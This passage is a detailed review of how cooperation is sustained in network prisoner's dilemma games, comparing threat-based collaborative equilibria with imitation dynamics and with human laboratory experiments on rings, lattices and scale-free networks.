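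They are less convincing about two punishers. They expect a defection to have only local effects because the loops have a typical size of order log N. A player can usually find a loop of about that length, but a typical equilibrium does not consist of such loops. *On the number of circuits in random graphs*, by Marinari and Semerjian, shows that the number of long loops grows exponentially with the size of the network, so they far outnumber short ones.

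In a network of a million players with four neighbours each, the loops of ten or fewer players together contain about 44,000 players on average, less than 5 per cent of the population. In a typical equilibrium with two punishers, 80 per cent of players cooperate, so most cooperators must be in longer loops.

The first-moment calculation shows how long the loops of cooperators are. Once we have chosen the cooperators and the two half-links that each will use, the half-links join at random. If we follow the active links from one cooperator, each new link is very unlikely to lead back to the start while many other cooperators remain unvisited, so the loop usually becomes very long. 800 cooperators form only three or four loops on average. The loop of a randomly chosen cooperator contains two thirds of all cooperators on average, and more than half of them with a probability of about 71 per cent.

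Marinari and colleagues found that, in practice, decimation typically produced a set with one loop through much of the network and a few small ones. Marinari and Semerjian likewise expect that allowing several separate loops instead of one doesn't change the leading term in the count.

One defection in a typical equilibrium with two punishers will therefore stop about 530 of 800 players from cooperating, on average. The main difference from three punishers is that the collapse is slower. It moves along the loop by one player per round in each direction and can take hundreds of rounds, so players have time to repair cooperation if they can renegotiate. A population can also limit the damage by choosing short loops, although few players could then take part. The damage is always local only when there is one punisher.

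### What adaptive players reach

Decimation and reinforcement are procedures a computer uses to search for an equilibrium. Real players would more likely adjust their behaviour to what they see around them. Dall'Asta and colleagues acknowledge that learning to coordinate on one equilibrium may be very difficult, even when exponentially many exist.

*Dynamics to Equilibrium in Network Games* (Cimini, Castellano and Sánchez, 2015) simulated such adjustment in two other games. In each round, a tenth of the players revised their choice. Under the best-response rule, they chose the action that would have earned them the most against their neighbours' last actions.

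In the best-shot game, a player gets the full benefit if she or at least one neighbour contributes, and contributing lowers her payoff by half that benefit. When players chose their best response to their neighbours' actions, they always reached a Nash equilibrium. Different runs reached many different equilibria, with similar numbers of contributors. For an average of nine neighbours, the mean-field formula predicts that about 19 per cent of players contribute, and the share in the simulations was slightly lower. When players instead imitated more successful neighbours, everybody stopped contributing. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because any player would then gain by contributing.

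In the coordination game, cooperating costs c and earns α for each cooperating neighbour, while defecting earns nothing. The outcome depended on how many players cooperated at the start. With an average of m neighbours and an initial share ρ₀ of cooperators, the mean-field calculation puts the threshold at

α = c/(mρ₀).

For nine neighbours and an initial share of one half, a player at the threshold needs five cooperating neighbours to make cooperation worthwhile. Well below the threshold, best-response play led everyone to defect. Above it, cooperation was high, though just past the threshold Erdős–Rényi graphs had many equilibria in which only some players cooperated.

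Neither game is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the local contribution game, defection dominates in a single round, so players who follow the best-response rule all defect once they have revised their choice. To reach a collaborative equilibrium, they would have to adapt their threats as well as their actions.

The coordination game captures part of this problem. If c/α is 2.5, a player cooperates when at least three neighbours do, and three is also the number of punishers she needs in the repeated dilemma at a cost of 2.5. But the coordination game also allows her more than three cooperating neighbours. If everyone has four neighbours and all cooperate, that game is in equilibrium, whereas in the repeated dilemma the players would still have to agree on which links carry no threat.

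Exchanging messages can help players find an equilibrium when simply adjusting their actions fails. Ramezanpour and colleagues gave players random payoffs on networks where everyone had three neighbours, and looked for approximate equilibria, in which nobody could gain more than a set amount by changing their action. Best response, the simple adjustment, did not settle on a solution. Reinforcement, which uses messages, found one easily when the permitted gain was large enough for belief propagation to converge. It needs no central planner, because each player uses only the messages from their own neighbours.

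## Do imitation and selection lead to the same conditions?

Most physics research on the prisoner's dilemma assumes that players copy others rather than calculate their best strategy. A strategy spreads when the players who use it earn more, either because others imitate them or because they leave more offspring. The game usually has only one round, so players can't threaten to punish defection later. Cooperation can then survive only if cooperators mostly meet other cooperators.

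### Copying without a network

Let a cooperator pay a cost c for each partner and give that partner a benefit b. In a large well-mixed population, everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. If a fraction ρ cooperates, a cooperator earns ρb − c per meeting on average and a defector earns ρb. Hauert and Szabó (2005), in *Game theory and physics*, describe the outcome with the replicator equation, in which a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average:

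dρ/dt = ρ(1 − ρ)[(ρb − c) − ρb] = −cρ(1 − ρ).

The right-hand side is negative whenever both strategies are present, so cooperation dies out from any starting point. The benefit b cancels because cooperators and defectors receive it equally often. With c = 1, the share of cooperators falls from 99 per cent to 50 per cent after 4.6 units of time and to 1 per cent after 9.2.

Unlike in the repeated game, a defector among strangers loses nobody's contributions.

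### Counting pairs

On a network, copying makes neighbours resemble each other, and the replicator equation ignores this. Pair approximation keeps track of it by following the frequency of each combination of strategies on a link. The payoffs also depend on neighbours of neighbours, so the method needs the frequency of three strategies in a row. It estimates this from the pairs:

p(s, s′, s″) ≈ p(s, s′) p(s′, s″) / p(s′).

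Pair approximation assumes that once we know the middle player's strategy, the strategies of the players on either side are independent. Belief propagation relies on a similar independence, but it describes a fixed set of equilibria and is exact on trees. Pair approximation follows a process in time and is generally inexact even on trees.

The best-known result from this method is in Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*. In their "death-birth" process, a random player dies and the neighbours compete for the empty place, with chances proportional to their fitness. We can also read this as a player who drops a strategy and copies a neighbour. Selection is weak, meaning that payoffs change these chances only slightly. On a large network where everyone has k neighbours, selection then favours cooperation if

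**b/c > k.**

If payoffs made no difference, n cooperators among N players would eventually take over the population with probability n/N. Selection "favours" cooperation here if it raises that probability, as *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* explains.

Pair approximation gives a short derivation of the rule. Let G be the probability that a cooperator's neighbour cooperates, minus the same probability for a defector's neighbour. A newcomer copies one of the k players around the empty place and so matches that player exactly. The other k − 1 are two links away from the copied player, and under pair approximation the resemblance over two links is G². Averaging over all k neighbours gives

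G = [1 + (k − 1)G²] / k.

One solution is G = 1, where everybody has the same strategy. The other is G = 1/(k − 1).

Suppose a cooperator and a defector compete for an empty place. Each has k − 1 other neighbours, and the cooperator has (k − 1)G = 1 more cooperator among them on average. This extra cooperator adds b to the cooperator's payoff, while cooperating with all k neighbours subtracts kc. The cooperator therefore has the advantage when b > kc.

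### What the rule means for the local contribution game

The local contribution game sets the benefit to 1 and charges one cost X for helping all neighbours. On a regular network this means X = kc/b, and the rule becomes

**X < 1.**

This is the case in which one punisher is enough in the repeated game. With four neighbours per player, the two approaches compare as follows:

| Cost X | b/c | One-shot play with copying | Repeated play with foresight |
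|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6.67 | selection favours cooperation | possible with one punisher each |
| 1.5 | 2.67 | selection favours defection | possible with two punishers each |
| 2.5 | 1.60 | selection favours defection | possible with three punishers each |

Both conditions compare the cost with the number of contributions that a defector misses. In the repeated game, a defector loses the contributions of γ punishers, and players can arrange for more punishers if the cost is higher. Under death-birth copying, a defector has one fewer cooperating neighbour than a cooperator, because players tend to resemble those around them. This difference is one however many neighbours they have, so copying alone cannot sustain cooperation when the cost is above 1.

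The rule also depends on how players copy each other. Ohtsuki and colleagues studied two other processes. In the first, a player compares the neighbours' payoffs with their own and may keep their current strategy. Cooperation then requires b/c to exceed k + 2, so with four neighbours the cost X must be below 0.67. In the second, a successful player reproduces first and the offspring replaces a random neighbour. Selection then never favours cooperation. A cost below 1 therefore does not guarantee cooperation among players who copy.

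### Why the two approaches disagree about sparse networks

If each link has a fixed cost, the rule b/c > k is easier to satisfy on sparse networks, because a cooperator's total cost rises with the number of neighbours while its advantage remains a single contribution. At a cost of 0.1 per neighbour, b/c is 10, so selection favours cooperation among players with four neighbours (total cost 0.4) but not among players with twenty (total cost 2).

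Players with foresight can cooperate in both cases, and denser networks help them by offering more possible punishers.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the models define the cost of cooperation. If X is a fixed total cost, the condition X < 1 does not depend on the number of neighbours, k. In a large population, sparse networks then have no advantage under copying, as long as k is small compared with the population size N.

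Under copying, the effect of hubs depends on how often each player updates. *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates* compares lattices, small-world, Erdős–Rényi and scale-free networks. When everyone updates equally often, the scale-free network requires the highest benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) and the lattice the lowest. When a player with k neighbours updates at a rate of 1/k, the order reverses, and cooperation can succeed even if b/c is below the average degree. In Dall'Asta and colleagues' model, the advantage of hubs does not depend on how often players update.

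### Repetition among players who copy

Some models combine copying with repetition. Players choose a rule for the whole repeated game, such as a trigger strategy, and copy the rules of successful neighbours. In most of these models, unlike in the local contribution game, a player plays a separate game with each neighbour, so they can punish one without harming the others.

A contest between the trigger strategy and permanent defection shows how much repetition helps. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, a review, summarises a network's effect in one number, σ. This is the extra weight that selection gives to a strategy's payoff against itself, compared with its payoff against the other strategy. For one-shot play, the critical ratio is

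(b/c)* = (σ + 1)/(σ − 1).

The rule b/c > k corresponds to σ = (k + 1)/(k − 1), or 5/3 for four neighbours. In a large well-mixed population σ is 1, and no b/c ratio is high enough to favour cooperation.

Now let the game last m = 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. Two trigger players earn b − c in every round. When a trigger player meets a defector, one pays c and the other gains b in the first round, and neither earns anything afterwards. Repetition therefore multiplies only the first payoff, which has the same effect as replacing σ with mσ. The resulting values of b/c are:

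| Average number of rounds | Copying, four neighbours | Copying, well mixed | Foresight, two players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | impossible | impossible |
| 2 | 1.86 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.11 |

With ten rounds, copying and foresight lead to nearly the same condition for cooperation. With two rounds, copying on the network favours cooperation slightly more than foresight does, because trigger players are surrounded by others like themselves.

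The agreement weakens when more strategies compete. In *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, Sun, Su and Wang (2025) let players adopt any rule from a large set. "Reactive" rules respond to the partner's last move, and "memory-1" rules to the last moves of both players. Players usually copy a neighbour, and are more likely to copy a successful one, but very occasionally they try a random rule. Sun and colleagues call cooperation successful if more than half of all moves are cooperative in the long run.

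They describe the network by a coefficient τ, which is simply the critical b/c for one-shot play. For endless games without mistakes, they derived the following thresholds under weak selection:

- reactive rules: b/c = (5τ + 1)/(τ + 5),
- memory-1 rules: b/c = (529τ + 239)/(239τ + 529).

On a regular network of N players, τ = k(N − 2)/(N − 2k), which is close to k when N is large. A population of a thousand gives these values:

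| Neighbours per player | One-shot play | Reactive rules | Memory-1 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.02 | 2.34 | 1.59 |
| 20 | 20.8 | 4.07 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 125 | 4.82 | 2.18 |
| 999 (everyone linked) | impossible | 5.02 | 2.22 |

In the last row, τ is −999. A negative τ means that no benefit is large enough to support cooperation in one-shot play, and that selection can favour spite, in which players lower their own payoffs to harm others. Repeating the game makes cooperation possible in this case too.

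Sparse networks have a much smaller advantage in this model. With memory-1 rules, going from 4 neighbours to 999 raises the threshold only from 1.59 to 2.22. When each link has a separate game, very patient players with foresight need only b > c on any network. The condition for cooperation is therefore stricter under copying even when the game never ends, partly because players keep trying rules that defect or that defectors can exploit.

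Sun and colleagues combine their results in a single formula,

b/c = (Lτ + 1)/(τ + L),

where L depends on the available rules, the length of the game and the rate of mistakes. When L is above 1, a lower value means that repetition helps more. L is 5 for reactive rules and about 2.2 for memory-1 rules, and it falls further if players remember more rounds. Longer memory is of little use in short games, which end before players have much history to use.

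For reactive rules that never randomise, any rate of mistakes above zero sends L to infinity and returns the threshold to its one-shot value. Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, helps to explain why. After one accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting until another mistake occurs. Over an endless game they spend equal time in all four combinations of moves, so each cooperates only half the time, however rare the mistakes are. Permanent trigger strategies, like those in Dall'Asta and colleagues' model, are even more fragile, because one mistake ends cooperation for good.

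### When watching others has a cost

Punishers must observe their neighbours, but most models subtract nothing from their payoffs for doing so. In *Phase diagrams for three-strategy evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games on regular graphs*, Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009) subtracted a monitoring cost from the payoffs of tit-for-tat players. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1, and defecting against an unconditional cooperator gives the defector between 1 and 2, called the temptation. Tit-for-tat players receive the same payoff from each other as cooperators do, minus the monitoring cost. Defectors gain nothing from tit-for-tat players.

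The three strategies can then replace one another in a cycle. Unconditional cooperators spread among tit-for-tat players because they avoid the monitoring cost. Defectors exploit the unconditional cooperators. Groups of tit-for-tat players expand among defectors because the group members support each other and cannot be exploited.

On a square lattice with four neighbours per player, all three strategies survived together at every temptation if the monitoring cost was low enough. At a temptation of 1.99, they survived together up to a monitoring cost of 0.468. Different parts of the lattice were at different stages of the cycle, so each strategy's overall share stayed constant. On a random regular graph, long-range links could synchronise the cycle across the whole population, which made the overall shares oscillate.

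The monitoring cost had an irregular effect on this graph. At a temptation of 1.6, the shares oscillated when the cost was 0.01 and were steady at 0.08. They oscillated again, with growing swings, at costs between 0.125 and 0.17, and were steady again at 0.25. At higher costs, everybody defected.

Szolnoki and colleagues predicted much of this with cluster approximations, which extend pair approximation to larger groups. On the random graph, pairs were enough to predict the oscillations and their sudden onset. The lattice has many short loops, so they used squares of four players there. The predicted kinds of behaviour were correct, but the predicted boundaries between them were somewhat off.

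The cycle reveals a weakness that Dall'Asta and colleagues' equilibrium condition does not cover. As long as nobody defects, a player who threatens punishment behaves identically to one who cooperates unconditionally. In the repeated game, neither has a reason to change if monitoring does not lower payoffs. But if monitoring lowers a player's payoff even slightly, players who copy more successful players will stop threatening punishment, and defectors can then exploit the group.

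### Noise along a chain

Players may also make bad choices at random. *Selection pressure/Noise driven cooperative behaviour in the thermodynamic limit of repeated games* (Tah and Benjamin, 2024) studies players on a closed chain, where each has two neighbours and uses either tit-for-tat or permanent defection. It treats the two strategies as the two directions of a magnetic atom in the Ising model, a standard model of magnetism. The players respond to their neighbours' strategies instead of copying them.

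A parameter β measures how reliably players choose the better strategy. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows the noise disappears. The share of tit-for-tat players minus the share of defectors is

μ = sinh(βF) / √[sinh²(βF) + e^(−4βJ)].

Here F measures the general advantage of tit-for-tat and J the advantage of matching one's neighbours. Tah and Benjamin use payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating against a defector. This gives

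F = ¼[2/(1 − δ) − 5] and J = ¼[(4 − 2δ)/(1 − δ) − 5].

F changes sign at δ = 0.6, where Tah and Benjamin report the switch from defection to tit-for-tat. They identify this point with the condition for mutual tit-for-tat to be an equilibrium, but that is a different condition, which gives (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

At δ = 0.55, for example, tit-for-tat earns 0.44 more than defection against a tit-for-tat neighbour, so mutual tit-for-tat is an equilibrium. But it earns 1 less than defection against a defector, so it is the better choice only if the neighbour uses tit-for-tat with a probability of at least 69 per cent. A population that keeps making random changes therefore settles on defection. At β = 1, the formula gives 36 per cent tit-for-tat players at δ = 0.55 and 97 per cent at δ = 0.7. At β = 10 and δ = 0.55, almost nobody uses tit-for-tat.

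The change that Tah and Benjamin describe as a noise-driven phase transition is sharp only in the limit of zero noise. At any nonzero noise level, μ varies smoothly with δ, as is usual for one-dimensional chains with short-range interactions.

A chain can nevertheless show an abrupt change in how long cooperation takes to appear. In *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma on a Cycle* (2011), all players follow the same adaptive strategy, and a parameter p sets how forgiving they are. The paper proves that cooperation emerges quickly when p is at least 0.870 and takes exponentially long when p is small. Simulations suggest that the change happens when p is between 0.5 and 0.6.

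### Where averaged equations succeed and fail

The rule b/c > k assumes weak selection. Hauert and Szabó simulated strong selection on a square lattice with four neighbours per player. Mutual cooperation on one link was worth 1. Each player compared payoffs with a random neighbour and, if the neighbour was 0.5 ahead, copied its strategy with a probability of over 99 per cent.

With the cost of cooperation measured by r = c/(b − c), pair approximation predicted that cooperators would survive up to r = 0.290, but in the simulations they died out at r = 0.02112. The predicted limit corresponds to a b/c of about 4.4 and an X of 0.90, and the simulated limit to a b/c of about 48 and an X of 0.08. Near extinction, cooperators survive only in small clusters, which pair approximation describes poorly.

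The approximation also ignores everything about the network except the number of neighbours per player, so it gives the same answer for a lattice and a random regular graph if that number is the same. *Topological Traps in Evolutionary Games* (Segovia-Martin, 2026) shows that outcomes on these two networks can differ. Each network had 10,000 players with eight neighbours each. Players copied their most successful neighbour if that neighbour had earned more than they had. Mutual cooperation gave each player a payoff of 1, defecting against a cooperator gave the temptation payoff T, and all other payoffs were 0.

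On the random graph, about 92 per cent of players cooperated up to T = 1.10, but only 19 per cent did at T = 1.45, and around a tenth of a per cent did from T = 1.55 onwards. On the lattice, the share was still 43 per cent at T = 1.60 and 21 per cent at T = 1.65, and fell to 0.02 per cent at about T = 1.67. Because the two networks gave such different results at T = 1.60, an equation based only on the number of neighbours could not be right for both.

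The few cooperators who survive at high temptation form different shapes on the two networks. On the lattice they form solid rectangles of at least three by three. In a block of nine, the central player earns 8 and a player in the middle of a side earns 5, while the best-placed defector outside earns 3T. The block can therefore expand when T is below 5/3. Between 5/3 and 8/3 it survives but doesn't grow, because the players on its edge still copy the central player.

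Such blocks almost never occur in the random graph, where the surviving groups are mostly stars, each with a central cooperator and eight cooperating neighbours. The centre earns 8, so the outer players keep copying it, although they each earn only 1 and would earn T by defecting. Copying can thus preserve cooperation in a group where players with foresight would defect unless threatened with punishment.

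*Phase transitions in the Prisoner's Dilemma game on the Barabási-Albert graph* (2025) applies pair approximation to a scale-free network of 10,000 players, with an average of four neighbours each. Both players on a link pay to maintain it, whether or not they cooperate. On a regular network, everyone would pay the same amount, so this cost would make no difference. On a scale-free network, hubs pay more because they have more links, which reduces their payoff advantage over the players who tend to copy them.

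At a temptation of 1.1, almost everyone cooperated until the cost per link reached about 0.58, close to the approximation's limit of 0.59015. Above that limit, the equations predicted almost universal defection, but cooperators and defectors coexisted in the simulations. Close to the limit, the population switched back and forth between the two states as individual hubs changed strategy, an effect that equations for average frequencies cannot reproduce.

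Pair approximation does better when a third strategy prevents extinction. Hauert and Szabó let players opt out of the game for a safe payoff of 0.3, which led to oscillations. On random regular graphs, the approximation reproduced the size and onset of these oscillations. It predicted that they would grow until strategies disappeared above r = 0.298, whereas in simulations this happened above r = 0.263.

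### Deciding together

Cooperation can also arise without copying or threats if neighbours sometimes make decisions jointly. *Collaboration drives phase transitions towards cooperation in prisoner's dilemma* (Das Bairagya, Newton and Chakraborty, 2026) models players on a ring who play one-shot games with both neighbours. With probability p, a player and one neighbour revise their choices together, and they change only if neither loses and at least one gains. Otherwise the player decides alone and defects.

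Suppose two neighbouring defectors consider cooperating. Each would gain b from the other and lose c for each of its two neighbours, so they agree if b > 2c. In simulations with p between 0 and 1, everyone ends up defecting if b is at most 2c, and cooperation persists at a fluctuating level if b is higher. Pair approximation matched this level closely for every p, but the mean-field equation became inaccurate when joint decisions were common, because it leaves out the resemblance between partners.

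On a ring, b > 2c means X < 1. This is the same condition as in the rule of Ohtsuki and colleagues, but here it holds because a player who joins an agreement gains one contribution for each partner in the group. More generally, a member with j partners gains from a joint switch to cooperation if j > X, which is almost the same as requiring a cooperator to have at least X punishers. Unlike collaborative equilibria, the agreements are not enforced. A member who later decides alone will defect, so cooperation lasts only if players keep making new agreements.

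In *Collaboration leads to cooperation on sparse networks*, Angus and Newton (2020) allowed groups of up to five connected players to decide together in a population of 32. Nobody cooperated in the long run without joint decisions. When joint decisions were frequent, cooperation exceeded 70 per cent on some sparse networks but vanished on dense ones.

The limit on group size explains why. In the main example, cooperating costs 1 per neighbour and gives that neighbour 3, so a player needs at least a third of their neighbours in the group. A player with six neighbours needs two partners, so a group of three is large enough. A player with fifteen neighbours needs five partners, but a group of five includes only four others.

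## Do people in experiments behave as the theory requires?

Collaborative equilibria can describe real groups only if people cooperate conditionally, watch only some of their neighbours, and settle who watches whom. Dall'Asta and colleagues also predict that denser groups and central players cooperate more, that extra cooperating neighbours do not always help, and that cooperation requires a critical mass when costs are high. Experiments can check these predictions.

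The theorists already knew some of the experimental results when they wrote their paper. They cite four of the experiments described below, all from 2011 or earlier, and present their results partly as an explanation of those findings. Agreement with a known finding is weaker support than a successful prediction, because theorists can choose assumptions that fit the finding. The experiments from 2012 onwards are therefore a harder test of the theory.

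Many of these experiments use a benefit b and a cost c for each of k neighbours. In the units of the local contribution game, the cost is X = kc/b.

### Conditional cooperation

The theory assumes conditional cooperation, and the evidence for it is good. Suri and Watts ran online games in which 24 players, each with five neighbours, played ten rounds. Each player received 10 points per round and chose how many to contribute. Each contributed point gave 0.4 points to every neighbour and returned 0.4 to the contributor, who therefore lost 0.6. This made X 1.5 (0.6/0.4), so a cooperator would need two punishers.

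In 30 of these games, computers secretly took four of the positions. The human players contributed more when the computers always contributed everything, and less when the computers always contributed nothing.

*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) reports a much larger experiment, held in December 2011 after the theory had appeared as a preprint. The participants were 1,229 students from 42 Spanish high schools. Of these, 625 played on a square lattice with four neighbours each, and 604 played on a scale-free network with between 2 and 16 neighbours each. In each of 51 rounds, a student chose one action towards all neighbours. The student earned 7 from each neighbour when both cooperated, 10 when defecting against a cooperator, and 0 otherwise. On both networks cooperation fell quickly from about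 60 per cent to 40 per cent, then slowly to about 30 per cent.

Students who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if many of their neighbours had cooperated too. Students who had just defected did not respond this way and, if anything, cooperated less when more of their neighbours had cooperated. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues call this pattern "moody" conditional cooperation.

Trigger strategies also depend on a player's own past, since a player who has stopped cooperating never starts again. Real players are more forgiving. In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (Rand, Nowak and colleagues, 2014), defectors whose neighbours were all defecting returned to cooperation about one time in six. But some people may give up for good. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues suggest that cooperation declined slowly in their experiment because some conditional cooperators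 became permanent defectors, behaviour they compare to a loose form of trigger strategy.

### When more neighbours cooperate

Suri and Watts ran another 20 games in which the four computer players always contributed everything and were placed in two adjacent pairs, so that some people had two fully contributing neighbours. These people contributed more than people with no such neighbour, but less than people with one.

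Dall'Asta and colleagues say their model explains this finding, because a player needs a precise number of cooperating neighbours and is tempted to free-ride when there are more. But their equilibrium condition does not imply this. It depends only on the neighbours who would punish a player, so an extra cooperating neighbour who would not punish her should not affect her choice. The computer players never punished anyone, so if people had recognised this, even the first computer player should not have raised their contributions. A simpler explanation is that people like to match others' contributions up to a point, and then start to free-ride.

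### Dense groups

Dall'Asta and colleagues cite two early studies as evidence that cooperation is easier in well-connected groups. One of them, *Naive learning and cooperation in network experiments* (Kirchkamp and Nagel, 2007), compared repeated prisoner's dilemmas in neighbourhoods of different sizes and structures. It found that imitation played almost no role, and that some local structures had less cooperation than groups without spatial structure, whereas models of imitation predict more cooperation when people interact locally.

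This fits the theory, but the players did not know the payoffs and, according to Rand and colleagues, had to infer them from the results of each round. The benefit was five times the cost and players had four or ten neighbours, so X was 0.8 or 2. People who don't know X can hardly work out how many punishers they need.

The other study is Cassar's *Coordination and cooperation in local, random and small world networks* (2007). According to Suri and Watts, groups of 18 people played a prisoner's dilemma for 80 rounds on one of three networks: a ring in which everyone was linked to the two nearest players on each side, the same ring with a few links rewired (a "small world"), or a random network. Cooperation was lowest in the small world. Suri and Watts doubt that the network was the cause, because the difference was already about as large in the first 20 rounds and was no longer statistically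 significant once the analysis allowed for differences between sessions. Players had four neighbours on average in all three networks, so the study does not compare dense networks with sparse ones.

Suri and Watts likewise kept the number of neighbours fixed and varied only the clustering, which had no significant effect. This is consistent with the theory, which predicts almost no effect at a cost of 1.5. With five neighbours and two punishers each, the belief propagation formula gives a typical density of 83 per cent for a large random regular graph. A separate, fully connected group of six has 208 equilibria, with an average density of 82 per cent. Clustering should matter at costs above 2, which Suri and Watts did not try. Actual contributions fell over the ten rounds in all five networks.

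### Central players

The evidence for central players comes from *An experimental analysis of team production in networks* (Fatas, Meléndez-Jiménez and Solaz, 2010), which compared teams arranged in a line, a circle, a star and a complete network. Contributions differed significantly between networks, and the star was the most efficient of the incomplete ones. Dall'Asta and colleagues report that the player at the centre of the star contributed more than those at the edge, which they see as consistent with their own result for hubs.

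However, the links in that experiment carried only information. In a standard team production game everyone shares the output, so the centre of a star is special because everybody can see what that player does. The local contribution game also predicts that a hub cooperates more often, but the reason is that more neighbours could punish it.

The experiment with Spanish students is a more direct test. In their game, a defector gained 3 from each neighbour who kept cooperating and lost 7 for each one who responded by defecting. If γ of a player's c cooperating neighbours would respond, she earns 7c by cooperating and 10(c − γ) by defecting. She therefore has reason to cooperate only if at least 30 per cent of those neighbours would respond, a condition similar to a proportional cost of 0.3 per neighbour. At that cost, hubs on a star should cooperate far more often than spokes. Gracia-Lázaro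 and colleagues found no significant relation between the number of neighbours and cooperation. The network had few hubs, so the estimates for them are imprecise, but there was no sign of the predicted increase.

People do respond to their position in the network when it changes which choice is best for them in a single round. In *Efficiency and equilibrium in network games*, Gallo and Yan (2015) had 234 people choose an effort between 0 and 100 in each of 40 rounds. Effort was more rewarding when neighbours also made more, so well-connected players already chose higher efforts in the single-round equilibrium. In the experiment, people with more neighbours did choose higher efforts.

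Everyone could earn more than in this equilibrium if they all worked harder. Groups of nine in a circle partly achieved this, and groups of nine in a wheel, which has one central player, did so to a lesser extent. On irregular networks of 15 and 21 positions, this cooperation disappeared and people played the single-round equilibrium. Gallo and Yan moved people to new positions in every round, so nobody could threaten a particular neighbour. Their result still raises a doubt about collaborative equilibria, because these require players on irregular networks to coordinate on a far more complicated pattern than everyone working harder.

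### What happens as the cost rises

Rand and colleagues tested the rule b/c > k, which comes from models of copying and is equivalent to X < 1. They placed people on rings with one, two or three neighbours on each side and showed them their neighbours' choices and payoffs.

In the first experiment, 109 people recruited at Yale played 50 rounds with two neighbours each. The benefit was six times the cost, so X was 0.33. Cooperation stayed high when people kept their positions and declined when the researchers shuffled the positions every round. This agrees with both theories, because shuffling breaks up clusters of cooperators and also prevents players from punishing a particular neighbour.

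The second experiment is more informative. Its 1,163 online participants played 15 rounds without knowing how many there would be. The nine main treatments combined three benefit-to-cost ratios with three numbers of neighbours.

If δ is slightly below 1, the theory of threats' condition δ(γ − 1) < X ≤ δγ means that treatments with a cost of exactly 1 require two punishers, those with a cost of 2 require three, and those with a cost of 3 require four. If a group of cooperators does not extend all the way round the ring, the player at its end has cooperating neighbours on one side only, and at most k/2 of them. Such a group can therefore cooperate only if γ is no larger than k/2.

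| Neighbours | b/c = 2 | b/c = 4 | b/c = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | X = 1, whole ring needed | X = 0.5, pairs | X = 0.33, pairs |
| 4 | X = 2, whole ring needed | X = 1, triangles | X = 0.67, pairs |
| 6 | X = 3, whole ring needed | X = 1.5, triangles | X = 1, triangles |

Rand and colleagues found that cooperation levelled off in the three treatments with X below 1, taken together, but kept declining in the other six. In the last round, cooperation was significantly higher in the three treatments than in the six. The two theories make different predictions for the three treatments marked "triangles", where copying should fail to sustain cooperation but groups of three could sustain it with threats. The overall pattern favours the copying rule.

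There is weak evidence of the other pattern in the six treatments where cooperation declined. Of the treatments with b/c equal to k, final cooperation was lowest when b/c was 2, where the whole ring would have to cooperate. Of those with b/c below k, it was highest in the one treatment where triangles would be enough. But the reason may simply be that people are more willing to cooperate when it helps others more.

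The results are harder to reconcile with the claim that denser networks help. At a ratio of 4, people with two neighbours were in the group with stable cooperation, while those with four or six were in the group where it declined. Dall'Asta and colleagues' count of equilibria suggests that more neighbours should help when the cost is proportional to their number. But their result concerns how many equilibria exist and how many people cooperate in a typical one, and people may find it easier to settle into pairs than into larger groups.

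Earlier experiments support this. Rand and colleagues list two in which cooperation failed on fixed networks, one with a ratio of 3 and four neighbours, and another with a ratio of 2 and an average of 3.25 neighbours. At those costs, about 1.3 and 1.6, two punishers would be enough in theory. A cost below 1 doesn't guarantee cooperation either. Under the generalised form of the copying rule, the Spanish students should have cooperated, but their cooperation declined. Rand and colleagues suggest that high-school students may have experimented more, and they note that each network was tried only once.

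The threshold at X = 1 could arise without people copying each other. Rand and colleagues point out that when X is below 1, a cooperator needs only one cooperating neighbour to do better than if everybody defected. People might therefore keep cooperating as long as they don't lose by it. Collaborative equilibria have the same threshold, because below it two people can sustain cooperation on their own. Simple learning can also produce a similar result. In the simulations in *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* (2017), players with two neighbours cooperated more on a fixed network than on a shuffled one when the benefit-to-cost ratio was 6, but not when it was 2.

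None of these experiments isolates a critical mass. Cooperation declined on the rings with a ratio of 2, where it would have had to extend all the way round, but the copying rule also predicts that decline. The predicted collapse after a single defection is also untested. Suri and Watts found that people two steps away from the cooperating computers did not contribute more, so cooperation did not spread. In their games with defecting computers, almost everyone had one as a direct neighbour, so we cannot tell whether defection spread further.

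### Whom do players punish?

The theory's most distinctive claim is that a cooperator reacts to exactly γ neighbours, ignores the others, and is watched by the same people she watches. Suri and Watts, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, and Rand and colleagues relate people's choices to how many neighbours cooperated or how much those neighbours contributed, but do not report whether a player responded more strongly to some neighbours than to others. Their results therefore support conditional cooperation in general, which would also appear if people responded to all their neighbours equally.

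*The Vertical Cooperative* (Fatas, Meléndez-Jiménez and Solaz, 2018) addresses the question more directly with an experiment on patterns of punishment across networks in a repeated public goods game. But a player can aim a punishment such as a fine at one person, whereas withdrawing a contribution affects every neighbour.

*Reputation Effects in Social Networks Do Not Promote Cooperation* (Corten, Rosenkranz and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment on whether people consider the threat of punishment at all. 156 students played in groups of six for 40 rounds, and in each round every student played a separate prisoner's dilemma with each of two others. Mutual cooperation paid 40, mutual defection 20, defecting against a cooperator 60, and cooperating against a defector 0. In half the groups, students saw only their own games. In the other half they saw everyone's, so a defector could expect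 punishment even from people they had not yet cheated.

With trigger strategies, cooperation requires less patience when students have this information. If all students see every game, δ must be at least (60 − 40)/(60 − 20) = 0.5. If they see only their own games, a student can punish a defector only when the two meet again, which has a probability of 0.4 per round. δ must then be at least 20/(40 − 0.6 × 20), or about 0.71.

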